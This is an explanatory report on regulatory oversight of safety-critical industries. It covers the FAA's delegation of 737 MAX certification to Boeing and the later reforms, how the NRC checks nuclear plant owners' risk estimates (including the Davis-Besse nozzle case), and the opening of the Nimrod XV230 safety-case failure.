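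The reviewers also could not tell how items were chosen for the FAA's staff to review. Other authorities publish their criteria, which typically include how critical an item is, how new it is, and what past experience suggests. The reviewers thought MCAS should have counted as new, because it differed in important ways from the version on Boeing's military tanker. But Boeing had graded its hazards and described it in ways that made it look routine, so little in the files indicated that the FAA should review it directly. A regulator that relies on the applicant's own descriptions and hazard grades to choose what to examine will tend to miss hazards the applicant has underrated.

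Boeing also did not submit its hazard and preliminary safety assessments for MCAS until the stage when the FAA authorises its own inspections and flight tests, which the reviewers thought was much too late to influence the design. It gave the FAA a summary of the hazard assessment but left important assumptions in its internal documents. The FAA therefore could not judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work on MCAS was adequate.

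The reviewers believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That is plausible, though an earlier case shows that involvement may not be enough. In 2013 regulators grounded Boeing's 787 after two of its lithium batteries caught fire. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's safety assessment had left out the most severe effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had missed the omission in its review. FAA reviewers of MCAS would also have worked from the agency's own guidance, which was optimistic about how fast pilots react.

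### The office that oversaw Boeing

The FAA's Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office, in the Seattle area, had 45 staff in 2019, including 24 engineers, only 6 of whom were senior. It had one engineer for about every 62 members of Boeing's unit. Each of Boeing's airliner programmes had two of the office's technical staff, some of them new engineers with little certification experience. The office's engineers had to make the findings that the FAA had kept and also audit the ones it had delegated.

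The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought this shortage might explain why too few FAA specialists worked on the MAX. It recommended that the FAA have enough experienced engineers that staffing would not limit its decisions to keep a finding rather than delegate it. If an office delegates whatever it has no time to do, its staffing, rather than the risk, determines which work it keeps.

The inspector general had warned the FAA about its oversight well before the crashes. In his list of management challenges for 2012, he reported that the FAA had not adequately trained its engineers for their new enforcement duties, and that some offices did not effectively track or deal with delegated staff who performed poorly. He also said the ODA had significantly reduced the FAA's role in approving those staff. A 2015 audit found that the FAA had no comprehensive way to work out how many people it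 needed for oversight. FAA inspectors and engineers often recorded minor problems, such as paperwork errors, that had little to do with the loss of a critical system.

In February 2017, a month before the MAX received its certificate, three unions representing FAA staff objected to the agency's plans to reorganise certification. They said the Boeing office was busy meeting Boeing's certification needs and gave few resources to oversight, and that the plans would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 per cent. The FAA intended to rely more on audits after certification. The unions said these audits were unlikely to find an unsafe feature, and that if they did, many aircraft might already be carrying passengers and need expensive modification. They also thought it contrary to human nature to expect a company with a large financial incentive always to make the right finding.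 Unions have an interest in keeping their members' jobs, but the MAX did need modification after many of the aircraft were already carrying passengers.

Hiring more engineers would not have helped if managers ignored them. The House committee describes two disputes in which senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's specialists, one over the MAX's rudder cables and the other over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff from February 2020, 56 per cent of those in the certification service thought outside influence on the agency was excessive and affecting safety. Shepardson, writing for Reuters, quoted one employee who compared meetings with Boeing to a knife fight in which the FAA carried toy weapons.

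### Pressure on the delegated staff

Boeing surveyed its delegated staff in November 2016, when the MAX's certification was at its height. More than 520 people took part. Boeing asked whether they had experienced undue pressure, how often, and whether they knew how to report it. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee:

- 39 per cent believed they had experienced undue pressure.
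- 80 per cent of that group had met it in more than one situation, which comes to 31 per cent of everyone who answered.
- 97 per cent understood the process for reporting it, according to Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive.

In their comments, respondents blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and their double role, since the same person could be both Boeing's technical expert and the FAA's representative on a subject.

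The 39 per cent figure may be too high, because people who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. If the unit had 1,500 members at the time and none of those who did not respond had felt pressure, the true share would be about 14 per cent, or some 200 people. Respondents also judged for themselves what counted as undue pressure. Bloomberg reported that the survey covered staff working on a range of airliners, so it cannot show that pressure changed any finding about MCAS. But even 14 per cent would be high for a group whose value to the FAA depended on its independence. Muilenburg's figure of 97 per cent does not resolve this concern, because an engineer can know how to report a manager and still think it unwise to do so.

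The Joint Authorities Technical Review found "signs of undue pressure" on Boeing's delegated engineers, which it thought might come from conflicting priorities. The FAA's oversight office had interviewed these engineers, made a formal finding about pressure and required Boeing to correct the problem. A settlement between Boeing and the FAA, in force from January 2016, had already barred the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA from advocating for the company. In 2020 the FAA proposed a fine of $1.25 million, alleging that Boeing had put undue pressure on delegated staff.

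Employment can affect judgement even without direct pressure. On the MAX, delegated engineers who knew of the slow reaction in the simulator or the reliance on one sensor did not tell the FAA, and the House committee found that in several cases no rule required them to. They seem to have thought their duty was to check compliance with each requirement, not to pass on a colleague's worry.

### The case for delegation

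Most of the world's aviation authorities delegate certification work because the people who understand a design usually work for its manufacturer. The FAA would have needed a Boeing office about twelve times as large to take over the work of only a third of Boeing's unit. Many of the recruits would have had to come from Boeing or its competitors, and their knowledge would have become outdated as designs changed. Delegation also lets a small staff concentrate on the riskiest features, if it can identify them.

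Defenders of the system also point to its safety record. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while flying more than 10 million flights a year. This is strong evidence that a system with a lot of delegation can be extremely safe, but weaker evidence for the ODA. Many of the aircraft flying in those years were certified when the FAA still appointed individual engineers, and pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to the record. The count also leaves out the two MAX crashes, because foreign airlines were flying those FAA-certified aircraft.

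The Joint Authorities Technical Review, whose members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator is adequately engaged. But the chair's covering letter states that the recommendations do not address whether the ODA concept is desirable. The reviewers objected to how the FAA had delegated on the MAX, where the FAA delegated findings on a system it did not understand. They asked for a better-staffed FAA office, more direct FAA involvement in safety-critical areas, and a less bureaucratic ODA in which engineers could speak to the FAA without fear.

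### The 2020 Act

Congress kept the ODA but tried to fix it with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. Several of the act's provisions concern the independence of delegated staff or the information the FAA can see.

| Provision | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Approval of staff | The FAA must approve each person whom a design company selects for its ODA unit from January 2022 onwards. |
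| Interference | A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer may not interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA, on pain of a civil penalty. |
| FAA advisers | The FAA must assign its own specialists to advise and monitor the members who make findings of compliance. |
| Disclosure | A manufacturer must give the FAA safety-critical information about an airliner even where the FAA has delegated the related findings. |
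| Limits on delegation | For a critical design feature, including a novel one, the FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the findings or the review of the safety assessment. |
| Safety management | Manufacturers must run a formal safety management system, with a code of ethics that makes safety the highest priority. |
| Expert panel | The FAA must convene outside and inside experts to review each ODA for the design and production of airliners. |

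The first provision restores part of the control the FAA gave up in 2009, since Boeing can no longer appoint the unit's members by itself. The FAA can refuse a candidate, but Boeing still proposes the names, pays the salaries and ranks people for layoffs. A speaker at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on the expert panel's report therefore overstated the change when saying that the Act had put the FAA "in charge of these employees". The ban on interference is aimed at harassment, threats and conflicting duties, which are easier to prove than retaliation by withholding a promotion.

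The limit on delegation responds most directly to MCAS. If it had been in force, the FAA might have had to examine Boeing's assumptions about pilots. But a feature counts as critical only if its failure, alone or with other failures, could be hazardous or catastrophic. Someone has to make that judgement early, so an optimistic rating like the one Boeing gave MCAS could still leave the manufacturer to review the feature instead of the FAA.

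The disclosure rule avoids this weakness because it covers any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, however severe the manufacturer rates its failure. Under such a rule, Boeing would have had to describe what MCAS did and how it could fail. The FAA would still have needed engineers with the time to read the description and the experience to see what was wrong. For this reason, the Act also required the FAA to build its own expertise in human factors, the study of how people perform when they work with machines.

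### What the delegated staff told the expert panel

The Act's expert panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys, and conducted over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees. Boeing had already separated the management of its ODA unit from its design engineers and business units in 2021 and appointed an ombudsperson for the unit in 2022.

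The panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them. Pay and furlough rankings still gave managers a way to punish a member. Some members said that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers' behaviour changed or they received new assignments they had not asked for. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, and Boeing's written procedures still described the previous structure.

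Boeing's annual audit of its delegated engineers shows how difficult it is to separate their work for the FAA from company management. The FAA requires the audit, which evaluates how well each engineer performs the FAA's work. Boeing gave a role in it to the engineer's company supervisor, who also influenced the engineer's pay and career. An engineer who had refused to approve something the supervisor's project needed might then need that supervisor to judge the refusal favorably. The panel asked Boeing and the FAA to consider removing such supervisors from the audit.

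Many employees also doubted that Speak Up, Boeing's confidential reporting system, was anonymous, and preferred to tell their managers. But managers could end up investigating reports from within their own chain of command, and the panel could not verify that anyone recorded and resolved concerns raised informally. Product safety made up only about 4 per cent of Boeing's annual incentive award for executives for 2022.

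Some of the interference came from the FAA. Its employees described cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's delegated staff, without consulting either. A delegated engineer's objection has little effect if FAA managers then give in to Boeing.

The panel did not report to the FAA how common these problems were. Interviews can show that a problem exists, but they are not a reliable way to measure how often it occurs, and some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of how well its reforms were working. Boeing provided none, so the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring the reforms.

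Boeing's surveys give a rough idea of the trend. In 2019, 44 per cent of the delegated engineers surveyed reported undue pressure and 37 per cent worried about retaliation, according to The Spokesman-Review. In 2022, 49 per cent thought that interference by management had eased, 45 per cent saw no change and 6 per cent thought it had worsened. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* describes a survey that Boeing commissioned from an outside firm, which found 24.1 per cent still concerned about retaliation. These figures suggest real improvement, but they also mean that about a quarter of the people who exercised the FAA's judgement inside Boeing still thought they might be punished for honesty.

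The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepts all 53 of the panel's recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The panel gave Boeing six months to produce a plan of action, but the FAA's administrator, Mike Whitaker, shortened this to 90 days.

### The return of airworthiness certificates

The FAA has since let Boeing resume one delegated task, issuing airworthiness certificates. Each certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate, and issuing it is the last stage of production. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing them for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of problems with production quality. Boeing kept its ODA, which the FAA renewed for three years from June 2025.

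The FAA let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 29 September 2025, with Boeing and the agency alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). The FAA said it based the decision on a review of Boeing's production quality, and that the change would let its own inspectors spend more time watching critical stages of assembly. On 17 July 2026, it announced that Boeing could issue all certificates for both models from 20 July (FAA, 2026). It said that, over eight months, the findings on production quality had been comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates.

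Boeing's inspectors regained their authority while production was rising. The FAA had capped MAX output at 38 aircraft a month after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the limit had reached 47 by the summer of 2026.

The alternating weeks were a sensible test because they let the FAA compare Boeing's findings with its own, on similar aircraft from the same factories, before it extended the delegation. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own, and both sets of inspectors could have missed the same defects. The FAA's announcements also don't include counts of what each side found. The test is still better evidence than a company's assurance that its staff are independent.

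The decision does not change who approves a design. As Airways pointed out, Boeing is not recertifying the MAX or the 787 as types. An inspector checks whether a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is in a condition to fly. Someone who approves a safety analysis must judge whether the design itself is safe, including whether the hazard grades and the assumptions about pilots are right. Even the most careful final inspection of a MAX in 2018 would have found MCAS installed as the FAA had approved it, relying on one sensor.

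The FAA could not use the same turn-taking to test delegated design work. Boeing delivers dozens of aircraft a month but certifies a new type only every several years, and a mistaken hazard grade may not cause an accident until long afterwards. The nearest equivalent would be for FAA engineers to repeat a random sample of delegated findings without first seeing Boeing's answers. Comparing the two sets of answers would show how often they differ and whether Boeing's are usually more lenient.

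## Nuclear plant owners' risk figures and the regulator's own models

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own risk model of each operating nuclear plant, which it can use to check an owner's risk estimate for an event. Comparing the two results gives some idea of how much the owner's interest affects its estimate.

### How owners calculate core damage frequency

Plant owners estimate accident risk with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that calculates the frequency of accidents from the probabilities of component failures and human errors. Its main result is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that damage the nuclear fuel. A value of 5 × 10⁻⁵ means an average of one such accident per 20,000 years of reactor operation.

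Analysts begin with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power, and estimate how often it occurs. They then draw an event tree, which branches at each safety system that has to respond. After a pipe break, the tree branches on whether the reactor shuts down, whether the first emergency pump supplies water, and so on. The probability of each branch usually comes from a fault tree, which breaks a failure down into its possible causes. A pump, for example, might fail because of a faulty switch, a closed valve or a lost power supply. The analysts multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along each path, then add up the results for all paths that end in core damage, across every initiating event, to get the core damage frequency.

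Fuller PRAs also estimate how often radioactive material would escape from the containment building, and the fullest estimate the harm to people nearby. The NRC wants the risk of death from a reactor accident to add no more than 0.1 per cent to the comparable risks that people already face. For most decisions, it relies on two substitutes that are easier to calculate: the core damage frequency and the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material.

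In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required every owner to examine its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2000), a critique published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports that all of them chose to use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Owners have since used PRAs to ask for looser requirements.

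### What a low figure buys

An owner with a low enough risk figure can ask the NRC for more time to repair safety equipment while the reactor runs, or for fewer tests and pipe inspections. It can also ask to modify the plant, or to apply less demanding rules to equipment that contributes little to the risk. *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, gives the thresholds for such requests.

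| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | The NRC's usual response |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Considers the request, usually without asking for the plant's total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers it only if the owner can reasonably show a total below 10⁻⁴ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for a large early release are ten times lower. The NRC calls the lines between the regions "intentionally blurry", and a low figure alone is not enough for approval. The change must also comply with the regulations and preserve safety margins and multiple layers of protection, and the owner should monitor its effects. The NRC could in theory have allowed larger increases, but it chose not to because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging. The thresholds are firm for the changes that owners can approve themselves.

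Each threshold applies to a single change, so twenty changes that each add 9 × 10⁻⁷ would all fall in the easiest category, even though together they add 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The guide's provisions for tracking cumulative changes are therefore necessary, but they work only if someone keeps a running total.

### How the NRC grades a violation

Risk figures also affect how seriously the NRC treats a violation. When an owner's poor work has degraded equipment, the agency estimates how much this raised the core damage frequency and gives the finding a colour based on that estimate. The bands below come from the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026).

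| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency, per year | Safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 10⁻⁶ or less | Very low |
| White | Above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | Low |
| Yellow | Above 10⁻⁵, up to 10⁻⁴ | Moderate |
| Red | Above 10⁻⁴ | High |

The colours help determine how closely the NRC supervises a plant, so owners have a reason to argue for a less serious one. An NRC panel with four voting members makes the preliminary decision on any finding that looks worse than Green. The owner can respond in writing or at a conference, but it has no vote on the final colour.

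A made-up case shows which inputs matter most. Suppose bad maintenance disables one of two identical emergency pumps for a year. A leak that requires a pump occurs once in 500 years on average (2 × 10⁻³ per year), and the other pump fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the crew has no other way to restore cooling, core damage frequency rises by about 2 × 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year. The table shows how other assumptions change the result.

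| Chance that the second pump also fails | Chance that the crew restores cooling another way | Increase per year | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | None | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Red |
| 1 in 100 | None | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Yellow |
| 1 in 10 | 9 in 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Yellow |
| 1 in 100 | 9 in 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | White |
| 1 in 100 | 99 in 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Green |

The same broken pump could therefore be rated any of the four colours. The first column depends on common-cause failure, in which a single cause, here the bad maintenance, disables several components that should back each other up. The second column is recovery credit, the probability that the crew will correct the problem before the core is damaged. It depends on estimates of human error. Analysts have plenty of data on how often pumps start, but far less on rare emergencies or on whether a hidden fault has spread.

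The NRC and the industry have argued over such inputs in real cases. The conference paper *Research Activities Associated with the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failures* mentions their discussions of how to treat common-cause failure when grading violations. The NRC explained its position in a separate report, *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*.

Operators' actions can matter just as much. In one letter to an owner, the NRC gave a preliminary grade worse than Green to a loss of cooling during a shutdown, although operators had restored cooling well before the water could boil. The event happened early in the outage, when no automatic system could inject water and the containment was not functional, so the result depended heavily on how likely the operators had been to succeed.

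### Peer reviewers and the NRC's models

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society have written a standard for PRAs that the NRC endorses. The standard sets requirements for each technical part of a PRA at several levels of detail and realism. The NRC expects the second level, which corresponds to current good practice, to be enough for most uses. Its Regulatory Guide 1.200 describes how an owner can show that a PRA is acceptable, including by peer review.

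The industry organises these peer reviews, generally with risk analysts from other plants, reactor vendors and consulting firms. These analysts know the methods and can spot a missing failure path, but many work for companies that also want the NRC to accept their PRAs. They also review only the owner's model and do not make an independent assessment.

The NRC can assess a plant's risk independently with its own models, called Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models. Its research office supports their development, and specialist analysts help inspectors use them to grade violations. The NRC also collects industry-wide data on how often equipment fails, so it does not have to accept an owner's failure rate for a pump or valve.

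The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) independence from plant owners is limited because it still relies on them to describe how their plants are built and run. In earlier years, its inspectors also used screening tables that drew on the owner's probabilistic risk assessment, according to the NRC's *Technical Basis for the At-Power Significance Determination Process* (2020).

NRC staff can also disagree among themselves. One employee filed a formal dissent over how the agency had graded a loss of cooling at the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi. In *Ad Hoc Review Panel*, Pedersen appointed a group of NRC staff to review the objection.

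### The 2000 critique and the reply

In August 2000 David Lochbaum, a nuclear safety engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) made plants look safer than they were. He listed six assumptions that he considered unrealistic. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's expert advisers, responded in a letter to the commission's chairman, titled *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"*.

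| Assumption | Lochbaum's evidence | The committee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plants meet every safety requirement | Owners reported 1,473 violations in 1997 | Counts mislead without an evaluation of their effect on safety |
| Designs have no flaws | Owners reported 3,540 design errors from 1985 to 1994 | Only about 8 per cent of design-basis violations in 1990, and 1 per cent in 1998, had some safety significance |
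| Equipment does not age | Most PRAs use constant failure rates, yet an eroded pipe burst and killed four workers in 1986 | PRAs generally do leave out ageing, but inspection programmes keep failure rates close to the assumed values |
| Reactor vessels never fail | The Yankee Rowe plant closed in 1992 because its vessel had become brittle | PRAs do not assume this; failure is so rare that it adds a negligible amount |
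| Workers rarely make serious mistakes | Human performance accounted for 5–8 per cent of risk in PRAs but over 90 per cent of the importance of 20 real events | Many experts think PRAs give operators too little credit |
| Only damage to the core matters | An accident in a spent-fuel pool could kill tens of thousands | Analysts should assess fuel pools too |

The committee was right that a count of violations is a poor measure of risk. Lochbaum's comparison on human performance is also weaker than it looks, because something had already gone wrong in all 20 events. Human error will be more prominent in such a sample than in a model of everything that could happen.

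Lochbaum's criticism was better supported on design flaws. In January 1999 the NRC's research director, Ashok Thadani, told the agency's chairman that risk assessments did not deal with them, and called this "a recognized weakness". He explained that a design flaw is either present or absent, so analysts cannot treat it like a random breakdown. That is a sensible reason to leave design flaws out of the calculation, but the omission makes the calculated risk too low by an unknown amount.

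Lochbaum's most damaging example was an analysis that the NRC itself had commissioned. He and another engineer had raised concerns about the spent-fuel pool at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC's analysis assumed that workers would start restoring cooling as soon as the water reached 125 °F. When the engineers objected, the NRC answered that the plant's licence required the pool to stay below that temperature and that workers knew to follow the licence. The engineers pointed out that the workers had no instruments to measure the temperature.

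The NRC kept its disputed, more optimistic assumption about how the workers would respond anyway. By Lochbaum's account, this lowered the calculated probability by a factor of at least 10 and perhaps 100. Like the FAA in its assumptions about pilots, the NRC was unrealistic about people even though it had no commercial interest.

Lochbaum also compared plants of the same design. Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas have the same blueprints, and both have a Room 3101 full of electrical equipment. But according to the owners' estimates, flooding in that room was ten times as likely to lead to core damage at Callaway as at Wolf Creek. Their estimates for a small pipe break differed by a factor of 20. In Tennessee, the Watts Bar plant at first appeared to be 13 times as likely to have an accident as its sister plant, Sequoyah, but only twice as likely after its owner recalculated the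 risk.

The committee replied that sister plants often differ in their supporting systems, procedures and control rooms, and that these differences should affect the results. It conceded that the choice of analysts and methods also affects the results. Some owners defined core damage by the water level in the vessel, and others by the condition of the metal tubes around the fuel.

These comparisons show that PRA results could depend heavily on who did the analysis, but they do not show that owners tended to underestimate their risk. A careless analyst could just as easily have overestimated it. The committee accepted that some PRAs were deficient, but doubted that the NRC would rely on them for important decisions. It agreed that PRAs needed quality standards and that the public should have access to the PRAs behind regulatory decisions. Without such access, Lochbaum had to work from outdated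 summaries.

### How far apart the estimates are

The committee reported that the NRC had compared the estimates in owners' risk studies with actual plant performance, and that the estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. One would expect this pattern from honest error rather than bias.

*Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017), a follow-up to the 2000 critique, compared the industry's and the NRC's risk estimates for ten of the violations that the NRC had graded Yellow or Red since 2000. The industry's estimate was lower in all ten cases and averaged 12.7 per cent of the NRC's. The estimates were closest for a 2005 violation at Palo Verde in Arizona, where workers had routinely drained water from the suction pipes of emergency cooling pumps. The industry's estimate in that case was half the NRC's.

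Lochbaum compared these ten findings with the ten most serious events from 1969 to 1979, for which the industry's figures had averaged 11.8 per cent of the NRC's. He concluded that the gap had barely narrowed. But the older group includes the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island, which both sides put at 100 per cent because it had happened. Without it, the average for the other nine is

(10 × 11.8 − 100) / 9 = 2 per cent.

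By Lochbaum's own figures, the industry's risk estimates rose from about a fiftieth of the NRC's to about an eighth. That is a considerable improvement, but an eightfold difference can still move a finding from Yellow to White.

The sample also exaggerates the gap. Lochbaum chose findings that the NRC had graded as serious, which left out every case in which the NRC's figure was low or the owner persuaded the agency to assign a milder grade. If two honest analysts make random errors around the same true value, and someone selects the cases in which one analyst's estimate was high, the other's estimates will look too low. A fair comparison would cover all findings, including those that ended up Green.

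Selection alone is unlikely to explain an average gap of eightfold with no exceptions, though it could explain some of it. Either owners tend to underestimate the risk when a grade is at stake, or the NRC tends to overestimate it, or the estimates vary so much that neither side's figure is reliable. Lochbaum's ratios don't show which explanation is right. But the errors in routine estimates are mixed, which suggests that owners choose more favourable inputs when they are contesting a penalty.

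The NRC does not always accept an owner's arguments. In September 2014 it gave a preliminary Yellow grade to inadequate flood barriers at Arkansas Nuclear One. The owner asked for a conference and made its case on 28 October, but the NRC kept the finding at Yellow in its final decision letter, *Arkansas Nuclear One, Units 1 and 2*.

### The delayed inspection at Davis-Besse

The risk estimate for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio concerned cracks in its nozzles, the metal tubes through which control rods enter the top of the reactor vessel. In 2001 such cracks turned up at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. If a crack ran around a nozzle, the pressure inside the vessel could eject the nozzle, and cooling water would pour out through the hole. On 3 August the NRC asked the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify a later date.

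There was good reason to suspect that Davis-Besse had cracked nozzles. All six other reactors from its manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, according to a 2004 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. But the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to keep running until its refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February.

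FirstEnergy offered several precautions in return, including a slightly lower operating temperature, which one NRC official dismissed as "window dressing". NRC staff gave more weight to a promise that one operator would stand by to start emergency cooling. After approving the delay, they learned that this operator would also have other duties.

The NRC estimated the risk in two steps. It put the frequency of a nozzle failure that would cause a loss of coolant at 2 × 10⁻² per year, partly on the basis of information from FirstEnergy. It then used FirstEnergy's own figure for the probability that such a loss would damage the core, 2.7 × 10⁻³. The increase in core damage frequency was therefore

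2 × 10⁻² × 2.7 × 10⁻³ = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

This roughly doubled the plant's normal core damage frequency, which was between 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.6 × 10⁻⁵. The NRC put the added probability of core damage over the seven weeks of extra operation at about 5 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 200,000. Multiplying the added frequency by seven weeks gives about 7 × 10⁻⁶.

GAO and the NRC later disagreed about which of these numbers to compare with the threshold. GAO used the yearly rate of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is five times the highest level at which the NRC normally considers a request. The NRC (2004) replied that this rate was only an intermediate step, because nobody had proposed running the plant for another year without an inspection. Averaged over a year, the seven weeks added about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which was within the guidelines. The NRC argued that if duration did not count, seven weeks of operation would be as risky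 as a whole year.

The NRC was right that duration matters. But under its separate guidance for relaxing a plant's operating limits, an added probability above 5 × 10⁻⁷ was unacceptable, and the NRC's own figure was ten times that. GAO therefore had the better argument about the thresholds, whichever risk estimate is used. The NRC also told GAO that it had allowed much higher risks at other plants, but it did not document at the time why it accepted this one.

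The agency has refused a longer delay at a similar level of risk. *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?* quotes its refusal to give the power company Duke two more years to meet a fire-protection deadline. The calculated increase in risk was about four times the highest acceptable level for a plant with very low total risk.

The omissions from the Davis-Besse estimate were more serious than the choice of threshold. The calculation covered cracks that might eject a nozzle, but not corrosion of the vessel by boric acid in the leaking water. NRC staff thought the water would flash into steam and leave harmless dry crystals. GAO's consultants replied that the staff should have expected some wet, highly corrosive acid to reach the steel, and that French plants had already found such corrosion. They also thought a proper uncertainty analysis would have shown that the figure was of questionable value.

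In March 2002, after the shutdown, workers found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the vessel head, leaving little more than its thin steel lining to hold the pressure. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle responsible had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of what the NRC allowed from unidentified sources.

The NRC later made a preliminary estimate that the chance of core damage during the year before the discovery had been 6 in 1,000. That is about 110 times the yearly figure it had used in 2001, but the two are not directly comparable because the later estimate also included faults in emergency pumps and in the system for recirculating cooling water.

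In a 1994 internal memo, the NRC had concluded that leaking coolant could corrode the vessel head but would need at least six to nine years to threaten its strength, so cracking was not urgent. For a leak that already existed in 1994, that period would have ended between 2000 and 2003. An inspection in December would have found much the same cavity, so the delay did not cause the damage. But the estimate made the NRC confident about a plant whose condition it did not know.

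The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the delay at Davis-Besse was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also found that the agency seemed to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant, though nobody could get that proof at Davis-Besse without shutting down the reactor to inspect it.

The NRC's *Notice to Editors* (2003) records that the five commissioners rejected most of the report as "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". They said the relevant experts had all agreed that a short delay posed no significant safety concern, and that the cracks found later were within the range the staff had predicted. They accepted only that staff should have documented the decision sooner and understood FirstEnergy's precautions better. GAO found nothing in the records to confirm or refute the claim about money.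 One official told GAO that he had favoured a shutdown because the data were too poor to show the risk was low, while others had relied heavily on the estimate.

The NRC mainly defended itself by saying that every risk assessment assumes the owner has provided complete and accurate information, as the law requires. The agency's own task force found that FirstEnergy's answers in 2001 were inconsistent with other information about the plant. For more than a decade, mainly because of cost, FirstEnergy had also put off a modification that would have made the vessel head easier to inspect. Regulatory Guide 1.174 still acknowledges that analysts cannot explicitly calculate how an organisation's performance affects its plant's risk.

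GAO did not say that the decision itself was wrong, given what the NRC knew. It recommended that the NRC define and document the uncertainties in its risk estimates and tell decision-makers how much weight to give them. GAO also recommended that the NRC track whether the lessons from Davis-Besse lasted. The NRC agreed, and GAO has since marked that recommendation as implemented.

### The 2026 changes to inspections

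The NRC revised its inspection programme in response to the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law intended to make nuclear regulation more efficient. The NRC's new rules for grading violations took effect on 18 May 2026. It kept its method for evaluating findings that may be worse than Green, so its analysts can still challenge an owner's figure with the NRC's own models.

The revision changed the criteria that separate a Green finding from a "minor" problem, which does not count as a finding. The NRC wanted inspectors to rely less on personal judgement. Staff who want to depart from the screening result must take the case to a review board and get a director's approval. This should make grades more consistent, but it may discourage inspectors from pursuing suspicions that the criteria do not support.

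The rules also let inspectors drop an issue if it is unclear whether a requirement applies, settling this would take a lot of work, and the safety significance is probably very low. The NRC aims to reach a final grade within 255 days for findings that may be worse than Green, and managers are supposed to balance the time analysts spend on a case against the need for a prompt answer.

Independent checking is most likely to weaken during early screening, because analysts normally do a detailed calculation only after someone has judged a problem potentially serious. At Davis-Besse, NRC inspectors had noted leaks, corrosion and acid deposits for years, but the regional office's assessments between February 1997 and March 2000 mentioned leakage only once. The NRC could test the new criteria by running its models on a random sample of problems that inspectors had classed as minor.

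## The Nimrod safety case and a reviewer that did not challenge it

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The independent adviser on Britain's Nimrod aircraft approved one without reading the reports behind it. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the NRC made its own calculation, though it used some of the owner's numbers.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent inquiry into the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

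### Fuel beside a hot duct

The Nimrod had a cross-feed duct that carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight, according to SPE, a society of petroleum engineers. *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing systems for certification, gives the air temperature as about 470 °C. The duct ran dangerously close to a fuel tank.

Haddon-Cave traced the danger to three decisions by the aircraft's manufacturers. They fitted the duct in about 1969, added a second hot-air system in about 1979 and installed permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. He thought fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling, collected in the bay around the duct and ignited there. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no fire-suppression system.

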